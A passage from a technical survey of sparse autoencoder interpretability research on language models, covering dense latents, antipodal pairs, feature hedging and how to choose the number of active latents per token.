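The constant $\rho_0$ is the density at which the quadratic term equals the linear one. With $\rho_0=0.1$, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens gets 1.01 times its ordinary penalty, one that fires on 10% gets twice its ordinary penalty, and one that fires on 50% gets six times. Smith and colleagues kept the linear term because a purely quadratic penalty pushes all densities towards their average, which removes the rare latents as well as the dense ones.

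They tested the penalty on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. The dense latents largely disappeared, while the rest of the density histogram kept its shape. At equal L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and with Gated SAEs, an older design that computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

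The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages over latents. Smith and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each latent and then use it to predict how strongly the latent would respond to other passages. They scored each latent by the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses. A plain average of the scores showed no clear pattern, but they prefer to weight each latent by its density, because a reader encounters dense latents more often. The two averages can differ greatly. In the earlier example of 16,384 latents with a mean L0 of 50, 60 latents have a density of 0.3. If those 60 scored 0.1 and all the others 0.8, the plain average would be 0.80 and the weighted average 0.55.

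The new penalty tended to give better weighted averages than the ordinary one, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Scores also rose with L0 beyond a certain point, and Smith and colleagues could not explain why. They did not test the dictionaries on practical tasks such as steering.

They also raise the more serious doubt that the penalty may only break each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Splitting does lower the penalty. With $\rho_0=0.1$, a latent with a density of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 3, while five latents that each cover a fifth of the same tokens incur a total of 1, and L0 stays the same. One commenter on the note objected that dense latents might be the axes of a real multidimensional signal. Splitting them would then move the dictionary further from the model's features even if interpretability scores improved.

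The experiment shows that a penalty can remove dense latents with little downside, but not that those latents were errors. Google DeepMind nevertheless used a frequency penalty for Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues released in December 2025. The penalty prevented dense latents from forming, so their absence from those dictionaries isn't evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals.

### Removing the dense subspace and training again

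The opposing case, that dense latents are real features, began with attempts to interpret them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Joshua Batson examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that reads from one layer and helps predict the outputs of several. They found plausible interpretations for six, most of them simple: content words, commas, newlines, places where a sentence could end. They had expected a dictionary with 30 million latents to split such broad latents into rarer ones. Since it hadn't, they suspected that all ten had some interpretable role. That seems too strong a conclusion about the other four, because a latent can also persist just by being useful for reconstruction.

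In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the training method itself produces dense latents. They trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then set that part of every activation vector to zero and trained a new dictionary on what was left. If the training method were the cause, the new dictionary should have had a fresh set of dense latents, but it had almost none. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents appeared as usual. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

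This is good evidence that the density comes from the activations. Removing a subspace with the same variance would have been a stricter control, since dense directions probably carry much more of the variance than an equal number of sparse ones. The experiment also did not test whether the language model uses the signals.

Longer training doesn't remove dense latents either. In all of these runs, their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

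### Antipodal pairs

Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To see why, suppose that the model carries a signal $s$ along a unit direction $d$ on every token, positive on some tokens and negative on others. Latent activations can't be negative, so a latent with direction $d$ covers only the positive half. A second latent with direction $-d$ can cover the rest:

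$$z_+=\max(s,0),\qquad z_-=\max(-s,0),\qquad z_+\,d+z_-\,(-d)=s\,d$$

A signal that is always present therefore shows up as two latents, each active part of the time. How often they fire depends on the activation threshold. If $s$ follows a standard normal distribution, the numbers are:

| Threshold | Density of each latent | Pair's contribution to mean L0 | Tokens on which neither fires |
|---|---|---|---|
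| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.32 | 68% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.13 | 87% |

In the last row, neither latent counts as dense under the 10% cutoff, although the signal is present on every token. A count of dense latents can also overstate the number of signals, because 60 dense latents in 30 pairs represent only 30 signals. It is better to merge each pair into one signed value, $z_+-z_-$, and report the number of directions. If the two latents never fire together, the density of the merged direction is the sum of their densities.

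A single latent could represent the whole signal if the decoder's constant offset moved the zero point to the bottom of the signal's range, but it would then fire on every token and add 1 to L0. A pair of latents, one for the positive half and one for the negative half, adds less than 1 if the threshold is above zero, though it misses small values. A sparsity constraint therefore favours pairs. The offset still determines where the positive half begins, which may be why an earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, finds that dense latents resemble the SAE's bias vector unusually closely.

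Allowing negative activations would make pairs unnecessary but would give each latent two opposite meanings. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) keeps the largest signed scores rather than the largest absolute ones, so that each latent is tied to one direction. A single direction makes sense for a feature such as "this text is Danish", which has no natural opposite, but is awkward for a quantity such as position in a sentence.

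To find pairs, Sun and colleagues give each latent an antipodality score:

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\ \cos\!\left(w_i,w_j\right)\cdot\cos\!\left(d_i,d_j\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the latent's encoder row and $d_i$ its decoder column. If these have cosines of −0.95 and −0.97 with the encoder row and decoder column of another latent, the score is 0.92. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score highly, because both cosines would be positive, but Sun and colleagues checked the signs and found no such copies. The score rises strongly with density, and most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The pattern held for JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and for a TopK dictionary on GPT-2 Small.

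Not every kind of dictionary has dense latents that form opposite pairs. Anthropic looked for such pairs among the dense latents of its transcoder and found none. Its most complementary latents, one for places where a sentence could end and one for places where it is unlikely to, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. A transcoder latent describes a step of computation, and there's no reason for each step to have an exact opposite.

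Pairs of opposite latents also have a less favourable explanation, based on GPT-2 Small. At layer 8, the same dense latents appear in dictionaries with different widths and training methods. The densest is active on about 40% of tokens and fires more strongly towards the end of the context. The next is active on about 35% and fires more strongly towards the beginning. Another, active on about 30%, responds very strongly to the first token and weakly to others for no apparent reason. A "repetition" latent, active on about 20%, responds most to things like series of dates or chess notation. The first-token and repetition latents always have an opposite, and the rarer member of each pair looks uninterpretable. It may exist only to cancel unwanted activations of the denser one, which would make it a failure of optimisation.

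Two latents can cancel only if they fire on the same token. According to the workshop paper, paired latents never do, so they can't cancel in the dictionaries it covers. For any other dictionary, counting the tokens on which both latents fire takes a few minutes and shows whether they could cancel.

### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues showed that dense latents reflect something in the activations, then tried to find out what by sorting them into six classes with automatic tests. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B.

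| Class | Test | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | Share of the changes in generated text that go the intended way after steering | 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder row's length in ten directions that barely affect the next-token scores | 0.2 |
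| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most boosted or most suppressed tokens that start with the same character | 90% |
| Meaningful-word | AUC for predicting firing from part of speech (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.75 |
| Principal-component | Cosine with the direction of greatest variance | 0.75 |

Latents that track a token's position in the text are the easiest to accept as real. To predict full stops, a model must track how far into the sentence it is on every token. Sun and colleagues measured this information by projecting the activation vectors from 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto each decoder direction, which also captures values too small to make the latent fire. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents don't respond to newlines inserted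 only for formatting, so they aren't just counting newline characters.

Context-binding latents, found in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text, but their meaning changes from one text to the next. One pair in layer 12 separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model which latent's examples the generated text resembled. For the eleven best-scoring pairs, the judge found the answer unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The direction may work as a register that holds the current topic, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out a fixed but very abstract meaning.

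Nullspace latents lie in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token comes next. Only about 0.4% of the latents in layer 25 qualify, but 75% of those are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense latents. They can still affect the output indirectly, because the model rescales the activation vector to a standard length before it computes next-token scores. A large component in one of these directions therefore shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less certain. Removing one pair of nullspace latents made predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the rescaling factor fixed. This is strong evidence that this pair has a function, but removing some of the other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

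Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. In layer 25, 114 latents pass the test for this behavior, and 21 of them are dense. Those 21 make up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. The latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens begin with that letter. A narrower latent for "Br" fires on 0.6% of tokens, so latents of the same kind can be dense or rare depending on how common their target is.

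Meaningful-word latents fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, mostly in early layers. On about 200,000 tagged tokens, this broad category predicted when many of these latents fired with an AUC of about 0.8, better than most single parts of speech did. The principal-component class is the least informative. It includes one antipodal pair of latents that reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance. The pair persists when L0 or the dictionary's width changes, but nobody has worked out what it means.

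The mix of classes among dense latents changes with depth, from structure in the early layers to topics in the middle and control of the output at the end. The share of latents that are dense is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The subspace spanned by the dense latents is similar within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, but changes between those groups and again at the end.

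The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues chose the cutoffs for illustration, and some latents pass more than one test. Nearly all the interpretation comes from one small model, with one width and one sparsity setting per layer. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features, but they know of no reliable way to distinguish these from real dense features.

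### Real subspaces with arbitrary axes

Even a latent that reflects a real signal may point in the wrong direction. Suppose position and word type each have their own direction and are both non-zero on every token. A dictionary aligned with those directions needs two signed values per token, but so does one rotated by 45 degrees, in which each axis mixes position with word type. Both have the same L0, so L0 gives no reason to prefer the aligned dictionary. If the features were sparse, L0 would favor the aligned dictionary, because the rotated one would need two values on tokens where only one feature is present.

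Retraining with different random seeds supports this view. The workshop paper finds that the dense subspace stays the same from seed to seed while the individual dense latents change. Dense latents that nobody can interpret may therefore be mixtures of signals that would be interpretable along other directions.

Later work found the same pattern among much rarer latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as recurring in another dictionary if that dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. Latents that recurred in at most 5% of the other dictionaries fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that recurred in at least 95%. The unstable latents also mattered less individually for reconstruction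 and prediction. But the subspace they spanned was largely the same in every run, so an unstable latent isn't necessarily noise.

Sparse dictionaries can also miss dense signals. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple model in which an activation vector has one stable component and random variation spread over many other directions. Suppose the stable component has length 1 and the variation, also about 1 in total length, covers 100 directions. The variation's typical size in each direction is then 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent for the stable component fires every time and the others almost never do, so about half of the squared length ends up in the reconstruction error. The density histogram would show one dense latent but not the variation.

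Sun and colleagues therefore suggest setting aside part of a dictionary for dense subspaces instead of forcing everything into sparse latents. One such design is Temporal Feature Analysis, which adds a dense code.

### Testing a single dense latent

Before testing a dense latent, a researcher should exclude special tokens and check whether its activation is nearly constant. If it is, mean-centring should remove the latent. Looking for the same latent in a dictionary with a higher L0 also helps. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that an L0 that is too low makes latents mix correlated features.

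The easiest tests are for position and part of speech. Sun and colleagues' cutoffs are a sensible starting point, but a match should also hold on new text, because trying many labels on one latent will eventually produce a match by chance. The antipodality score then shows whether the latent has an opposite, and the tokens where both fire show whether the two share one signal or cancel each other.

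Researchers can test a latent's effect on the output by replacing the activation vector's component along the latent's direction with its average value and measuring how the model's predictions change. The fair comparison is the same replacement along random directions with similar variance. Both the loss and the certainty of the predictions matter, because a nullspace latent may affect only the certainty.

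Removing dense latents may have only a weak effect on the language model's predictions. An early open-source test deleted all 2,041 latents with a density above 3.8% from a small dictionary. The pruned dictionary reconstructed activations less accurately than a wider dictionary of equal L0, but it preserved the language model's predictions slightly better. Some dense latents apparently reconstruct variance that matters little for prediction. That could justify ignoring them in a particular analysis, but it doesn't mean they are training errors.

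Another test, which takes more compute, is to retrain the dictionary after removing the latent's direction $d$ from every activation vector, $x'=x-(d\cdot x)\,d$. This also removes the opposite direction, $-d$. If a new dense latent fires on the same tokens, the signal probably occupies several directions, and the next step is to remove the subspace spanned by all the dense latents, as Sun and colleagues did.

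Researchers can train dictionaries with other seeds and check whether any new latent has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the original latent. They can also measure how much of the original latent's squared length lies in the subspace spanned by the new dictionary's dense latents. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have only about 2% of its squared length in a 50-dimensional subspace, so 80% would be clear evidence that the subspace had recurred.

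| Test | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Position, part of speech | Clear link on fresh text | Real feature with a known meaning |
| | No link | Undecided, like most dense latents |
| Opposite latent | The two never fire together | One signed signal: merge them |
| | The two fire together and cancel | Probably a training error |
| Effect on output | Larger than for matched random directions | The model uses this direction |
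| | No larger | May be unimportant for prediction, but not shown to be an error |
| Retraining without the direction | No dense latent replaces it | The density came from the activations |
| | A similar one appears | The signal has several dimensions: remove the whole dense subspace |
| Retraining without the whole dense subspace | Dense latents return in similar numbers | Training probably produces them |
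| Other seeds | The same direction returns | Interpret the latent itself |
| | Only the subspace returns | Real signal, arbitrary axis: interpret the subspace |
| | Neither returns | Probably an artefact |

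## Judging whether the number of active latents per input is right

Repairing both ends of a density histogram still leaves open how many latents should be active on an average token. The usual tool for this question is a plot of reconstruction error against L0. Researchers train the same design at several L0 values, draw a curve through the results, and prefer the design with the lowest curve. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, give typical numbers for TopK dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions:

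| $k$ | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.082 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

Reconstruction error falls with each increase in $k$ and is almost zero once $k$ exceeds the input dimension, so the curve doesn't show when L0 is too low. Judged by this curve alone, any L0 small enough for a person to inspect is acceptable, and choosing between 32 and 128 only trades accuracy for readability.

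In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value. Below that value, an SAE learns directions that mix several features, and this mixing improves its score on the sparsity-reconstruction plot.

### Toy models with a known answer

Their evidence starts with artificial data, where the true L0 (the average number of features actually present) is known. The smallest model has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 correlates at 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated.

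A BatchTopK dictionary with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovers all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained another with an average L0 of 1.8. They started it at the correct solution and training moved it away, so a bad starting point can't explain the result. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0, but none of each other's features. The component was negative when the correlation was −0.4 and absent when there was no correlation. When L0 fell below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

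The negative components are more worrying for language models, because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. For that reason alone, a latent for French poetry could end up with a negative "Harry Potter" component in its direction.

A larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. (The published firing probabilities, which fall evenly from 0.345 to 0.05, add up to 9.9, so one of these figures is probably slightly off.) Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. The dictionary trained at 11 recovered the features. At 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was affected, and those for the most frequent features were the worst affected.

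They also built a dictionary with exactly the right directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the incorrect dictionary that training had produced. The correct dictionary had the higher error at every L0 below 11. A plot of error against L0 could therefore make a training method that found a language model's true features look worse than existing methods.

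Mixing may not account for all of that gap, because the trained dictionary could learn a bias, while the correct one had its bias fixed at zero. The five-feature experiment gives cleaner evidence, because training itself moved the dictionary away from the correct solution.

### Feature hedging

The mechanism is called feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, first described it in dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features. Suppose that a dictionary has a single latent, which fires with strength 1 whenever feature 1 is present. Feature 2, also of strength 1, has no latent. The decoder can still lower the average error by guessing how much of feature 2 to expect. Its best guess when the latent is silent goes into the bias, and the latent's own direction carries the correction for inputs on which it fires:

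$$\text{bias}=P(2\mid 1\text{ absent}),\qquad \text{component in latent}=P(2\mid 1\text{ present})-P(2\mid 1\text{ absent})$$

| Relation between the features | $P(2\mid 1\text{ present})$ | $P(2\mid 1\text{ absent})$ | Bias along feature 2 | Component of feature 2 in the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
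| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

When Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent SAEs on these four cases, the latent picked up no extra component in the first case and picked up components with the predicted signs in the other three. Their sizes differ slightly from those in the table because the encoder also mixes features. In the second case, the extra component was about a quarter the size of the main one rather than a fifth.

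A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only in the positively correlated case. There, an encoder that responds to feature 2 makes the latent fire on extra inputs, which the penalty discourages. In the second and fourth cases, mixing causes no extra firing, so the penalty does not discourage it. Adding a second latent removed the mixing in the correlated cases, even at the lower penalty.

Hedging also occurs in real dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues took SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents, trained further, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. If the old latents had contained parts of features that lacked a latent, training should remove those parts from them once the new latents can represent the features. The effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents, but it was still present at 65,536. In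 one case, a new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most along its direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used to link stylesheets.

A low L0 creates the same shortage even when every feature has a latent, because the latent for a feature that is present often isn't among those selected. *Sparse but Wrong* works through a small example. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, features 1 and 2 occur together on another 40%, and the rest are empty. The true L0 is $0.4\times1+0.4\times2=1.2$, but the SAE may activate only one latent per input. Latent 2 points along feature 2, and latent 1 points in a direction proportional to $(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)$:

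| Direction of latent 1 | Squared error, feature 1 alone | Squared error, both features | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only ($\alpha=1$) | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| Mixture ($\alpha=0.6$) | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

The mixture more than halves the error. If latent 2 can also change direction, the error drops to zero. Latent 1 then points along feature 1 and latent 2 points halfway between the features, so each kind of input has its own latent. This dictionary reconstructs every input with one active latent, but latent 1 is inactive on half of the inputs that contain feature 1, and no latent represents feature 2 alone.

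Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK SAEs whose encoder and decoder share their directions. Turning latent $i$ of the correct dictionary slightly towards feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, reduces the squared error on inputs where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present but its latent isn't selected. The error on such an input changes by about $-2m_im_j\varepsilon$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, it grows only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Inputs of the first kind exist whenever some input contains more than $k$ features. In that case, a small enough $\varepsilon$ lowers the total error, so the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum.

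The proof assumes an SAE without biases. It therefore implies mixing even between independent features that sometimes coincide, but the experiments found none. It also can't account for the negative components, because the product of two positive strengths is positive. Both discrepancies disappear once the decoder has a bias to supply the average amount of an omitted feature. A latent then gains from mixing in that feature only if the feature's average is higher or lower when the latent fires.

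### Starting too low is hard to undo

The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two dictionaries on the 50-feature data, moving L0 linearly to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps and then holding it there for 5,000 more. The dictionary that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end.

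A plausible reason is that mixed latents are the best available solution when L0 is too low, so training converges to them and is hard to move away. When L0 is too high, any particular mixture offers less benefit, and training can leave it more easily. Anyone who changes L0 during training should therefore start above the target and decrease towards it, while watching for the latent deaths that lowering $k$ can cause.

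### Similarity between decoder directions

For a real language model nobody can compare latents with the true features, but mixing leaves a trace in the decoder. If many latents carry a piece of the same frequent feature, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|$$

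Suppose two unit-length latents should be perpendicular, but each has a component of 0.3 along a third feature. Their cosine is then $0.3\times0.3=0.09$ instead of zero. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near the same L0 when the researchers represented the features in 40 dimensions, where they can't all be perpendicular.

They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. As an independent check, they ran sparse probing on more than 100 tasks, which tests how well a classifier can recognise known properties from a few latents. The curve of $c_{\text{dec}}$ has a clear minimum on layer 7 of Llama and a long, shallow floor on layer 5 of Gemma. In both cases it bends sharply upwards when L0 drops below about 200, and probing works best near that bend.

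This is the best evidence that the toy results carry over, since neither measurement depends on the other. It also suggests that many public dictionaries are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is around 200–250, while most of the dictionaries they found on Neuronpedia had an L0 below 100. But their sweeps cover only a few layers of two small models, so 200 shouldn't become a default for other models.

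The metric is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at picking the best one, and its lowest point means little when the bottom of the curve is as flat as it is for Gemma's layer 5. It also agrees less well with probing at high L0 and requires a full set of trained dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked in toy models but took a lot of tuning on language models, partly because the metric responds to a change in L0 only after many steps.

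Mild mixing is also hard to detect. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, pairs of random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. If every latent carried a component of 0.1 along one shared direction, the average would rise only to about 0.018.

Finally, a dictionary can have a low $c_{\text{dec}}$ even if its directions are meaningless. The trivial dictionary with two opposite latents per axis would score about 0.0002 in Gemma's space, far below any real dictionary, because nearly all its pairs are perpendicular. The metric is informative only within a sweep where width, data and training method stay the same and L0 stays well below the number of dimensions.

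### Too low for some latents, too high for others

At a given average L0, some latents can fire too rarely while others fire too often. Suppose that feature A gives its latent a score of 1 when present, and unrelated features never push that score above 0.3. Feature B gives its latent a score of 6, but related features can push that latent's score to 2. A threshold of 0.5 would suit A, and 3 would suit B. With a single threshold of 1.5, the latent for A never fires, and the latent for B fires on some inputs that don't contain B. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 lets the latent for A fire when A is present, but makes the latent for B fire on even more inputs that don't contain B.

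Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They projected activation vectors onto the decoder directions and plotted a histogram of all the values. Heavy mixing should produce a wide peak around zero, since a direction that contains pieces of many features overlaps with almost every input. The peak was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. At 750 it was even narrower, but a separate hump appeared at projections above 10. They interpret this as some latents becoming cleaner while others became worse. That is plausible, but the histogram pools all latents, so it can't show which ones improved.

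JumpReLU can have a threshold of 0.5 for latent A and 3 for latent B, whereas BatchTopK has a single cutoff and can compensate only through the encoder biases. Biases are a poor substitute for separate thresholds because a bias that keeps a latent inactive on weak inputs also lowers its activation on strong ones. BatchTopK biases vary much more between latents than JumpReLU biases do, as expected if they are compensating for the single cutoff.

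On layer 12, the two designs performed about equally at low L0. At high L0, JumpReLU was clearly better at sparse probing and its $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose less. Its $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 250–300 rather than 200. In the 50-feature toy model, JumpReLU dictionaries also stayed near the true L0 of 11 over a wide range of the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. Such a plateau could be a useful clue to the right L0, but it may depend on the particular JumpReLU training recipe, which came from Anthropic.

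### Estimating the number from the activations

Other researchers have tried to estimate how many features are present without comparing decoder directions. In an early attempt, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, used classical sparse coding instead of an SAE. Like Hurley and Rickard, they considered a plain count of non-zero entries too sensitive to noise. One of their replacements is the average coefficient norm, which divides the average sum of the coefficients by the average largest coefficient:

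$$S_1=\frac{\text{mean of }\sum_i z_i}{\text{mean of }\max_i z_i}$$

If all active coefficients are equal, $S_1$ is the number of active entries. For a token with one activation of 10 and nine of 1, it is 1.9, compared with an L0 of 10 and an effective number of 3.3. Their other measure, the normalised loss, adds a charge for whatever the code fails to reconstruct:

$$L_{\text{norm}}=S_1+\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\lambda\times\text{mean of }\max_i z_i}$$

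On artificial data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, both measures tracked the true sparsity up to about 20 and then levelled off. The plain count was too high, partly because of how Deng and colleagues defined the true sparsity. Feature strengths were uniform between 0 and 1, and they counted each active feature as half a feature on average, so even a perfect count of active features would be twice the true sparsity as they defined it.

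They applied the measures to small models such as BERT and found the activations sparsest in the first and last layers. This comparison is still useful because it suggests that the same L0 shouldn't be used for every layer of a model. The absolute values are less useful today because they depend on the penalty $\lambda$ used to find the code, and they stop being reliable at an L0 well below the value of about 200 where probing peaked on Gemma.

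Lee and colleagues use the length of the activation vector to decide how many latents should be active. If the vector is a sum of perpendicular features, its squared length equals the sum of the squared feature strengths, by Pythagoras' theorem. Their top-AFA (approximate feature activation) design therefore activates the strongest latents, one after another, until the length of the code matches the length of the input. This sets L0 separately for each token, without anyone having to choose $k$.

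For directions that are only nearly perpendicular, they prove that

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{1+\varepsilon(M-1)}\le\lVert z\rVert^2\le\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{1-\varepsilon(M-1)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute cosine between two decoder directions. This bound is nearly empty in practice. Their GPT-2 dictionaries have 12,288 latents, so the upper limit exists only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00008, whereas two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036. A second gap in the argument is that length doesn't determine number. One latent at strength 10 and a hundred latents at strength 1 give codes of the same length.

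Top-AFA's L0 depends on the coefficient of an extra loss term, so the method replaces one free parameter with another. On layer 6 of GPT-2, it settled at an L0 of 2,037 with the recommended coefficient, 2,344 with double that coefficient, and 315 with a quarter of it. The very low error at 2,037 is little evidence for the method, because reconstruction is trivial with that many active latents in a 768-dimensional space. At 315, its error was 0.132, five times that of an ordinary TopK dictionary at 256. Top-AFA also settled at a high L0 in *ClasSAE* (2026), reaching about 1,184 in a comparison where the target was 380.

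### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

The toy models above have at most 50 features, so their results may not hold at larger scale. *SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a true L0 of 34. Feature frequencies follow a Zipf-like law, as word frequencies do, with a few common features and a long tail of rare ones. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child can occur only with its parent and siblings cannot occur together.

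The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each, and treated every latent as a detector for the feature it resembled most. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

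Raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision, so no value lets a latent detect every occurrence without false positives. An L0 of about 25 was a good compromise for most designs. That is below the true value of 34, which makes sense for a dictionary that can cover only a quarter of the features.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to quality. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88, and the directions closest to the true features, but they reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed best but recovered the features badly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, the F1 of the Matching Pursuit SAEs fell, but their reconstruction improved because they used accidental overlaps between directions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored almost the same as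 each other at L0 values of 20 and 25.

No SAE design came close to the F1 of 0.974 that simple supervised classifiers reached on the same activation vectors. The vectors contained the necessary information, and the features were linear directions, so a poor choice of L0 explains only part of what goes wrong in an SAE. It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to language models, because nobody knows the frequencies, correlations or hierarchies of the features in real models.

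### Does a real model have a true L0?

In artificial data the true L0 is a property of the generator. For a language model, the idea runs into several difficulties.

The right L0 depends on the dictionary as well as the model. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with only 25 latents on their 50-feature data, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are present in an input on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained traces of the other 25 features. A wider dictionary should generally have a higher L0, and a sweep at one width doesn't establish the right L0 for another.

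The right number of active latents also depends on what counts as one feature. On the token "Canada", a model may represent "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The count changes if "country in North America" is a separate feature rather than a combination of the first two, and it may not be possible to tell which from the activation vector alone. Graded features raise a similar problem, because somebody has to decide whether formality is present in a slightly formal passage. Deng and colleagues met this difficulty even in data they had generated themselves, when they counted a feature by its strength rather than its presence.

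A model may not represent all of its information as sparse linear features. The dense signals from the previous section are present on every token, and the threshold largely determines how much each adds to L0. Other properties, such as days of the week, seem to lie on circles. Lee and colleagues accept that a correct decomposition may not exist for real language models.

Even if the features exist, the data may not determine them. A classical theorem by David Donoho and Michael Elad guarantees that a sparse representation is the sparsest one possible if it has fewer than

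$$\frac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)$$

active entries, where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between two directions in the dictionary. In *SynthSAEBench* a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15 on average, so $\mu$ is at least that large and the guarantee covers at most three active features, not 34. This is a worst-case condition, and recovery often succeeds well beyond it. But language models probably make the problem harder. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), correlations in their activations lead to dictionaries with many similar directions, which violates the standard assumptions of sparse recovery.

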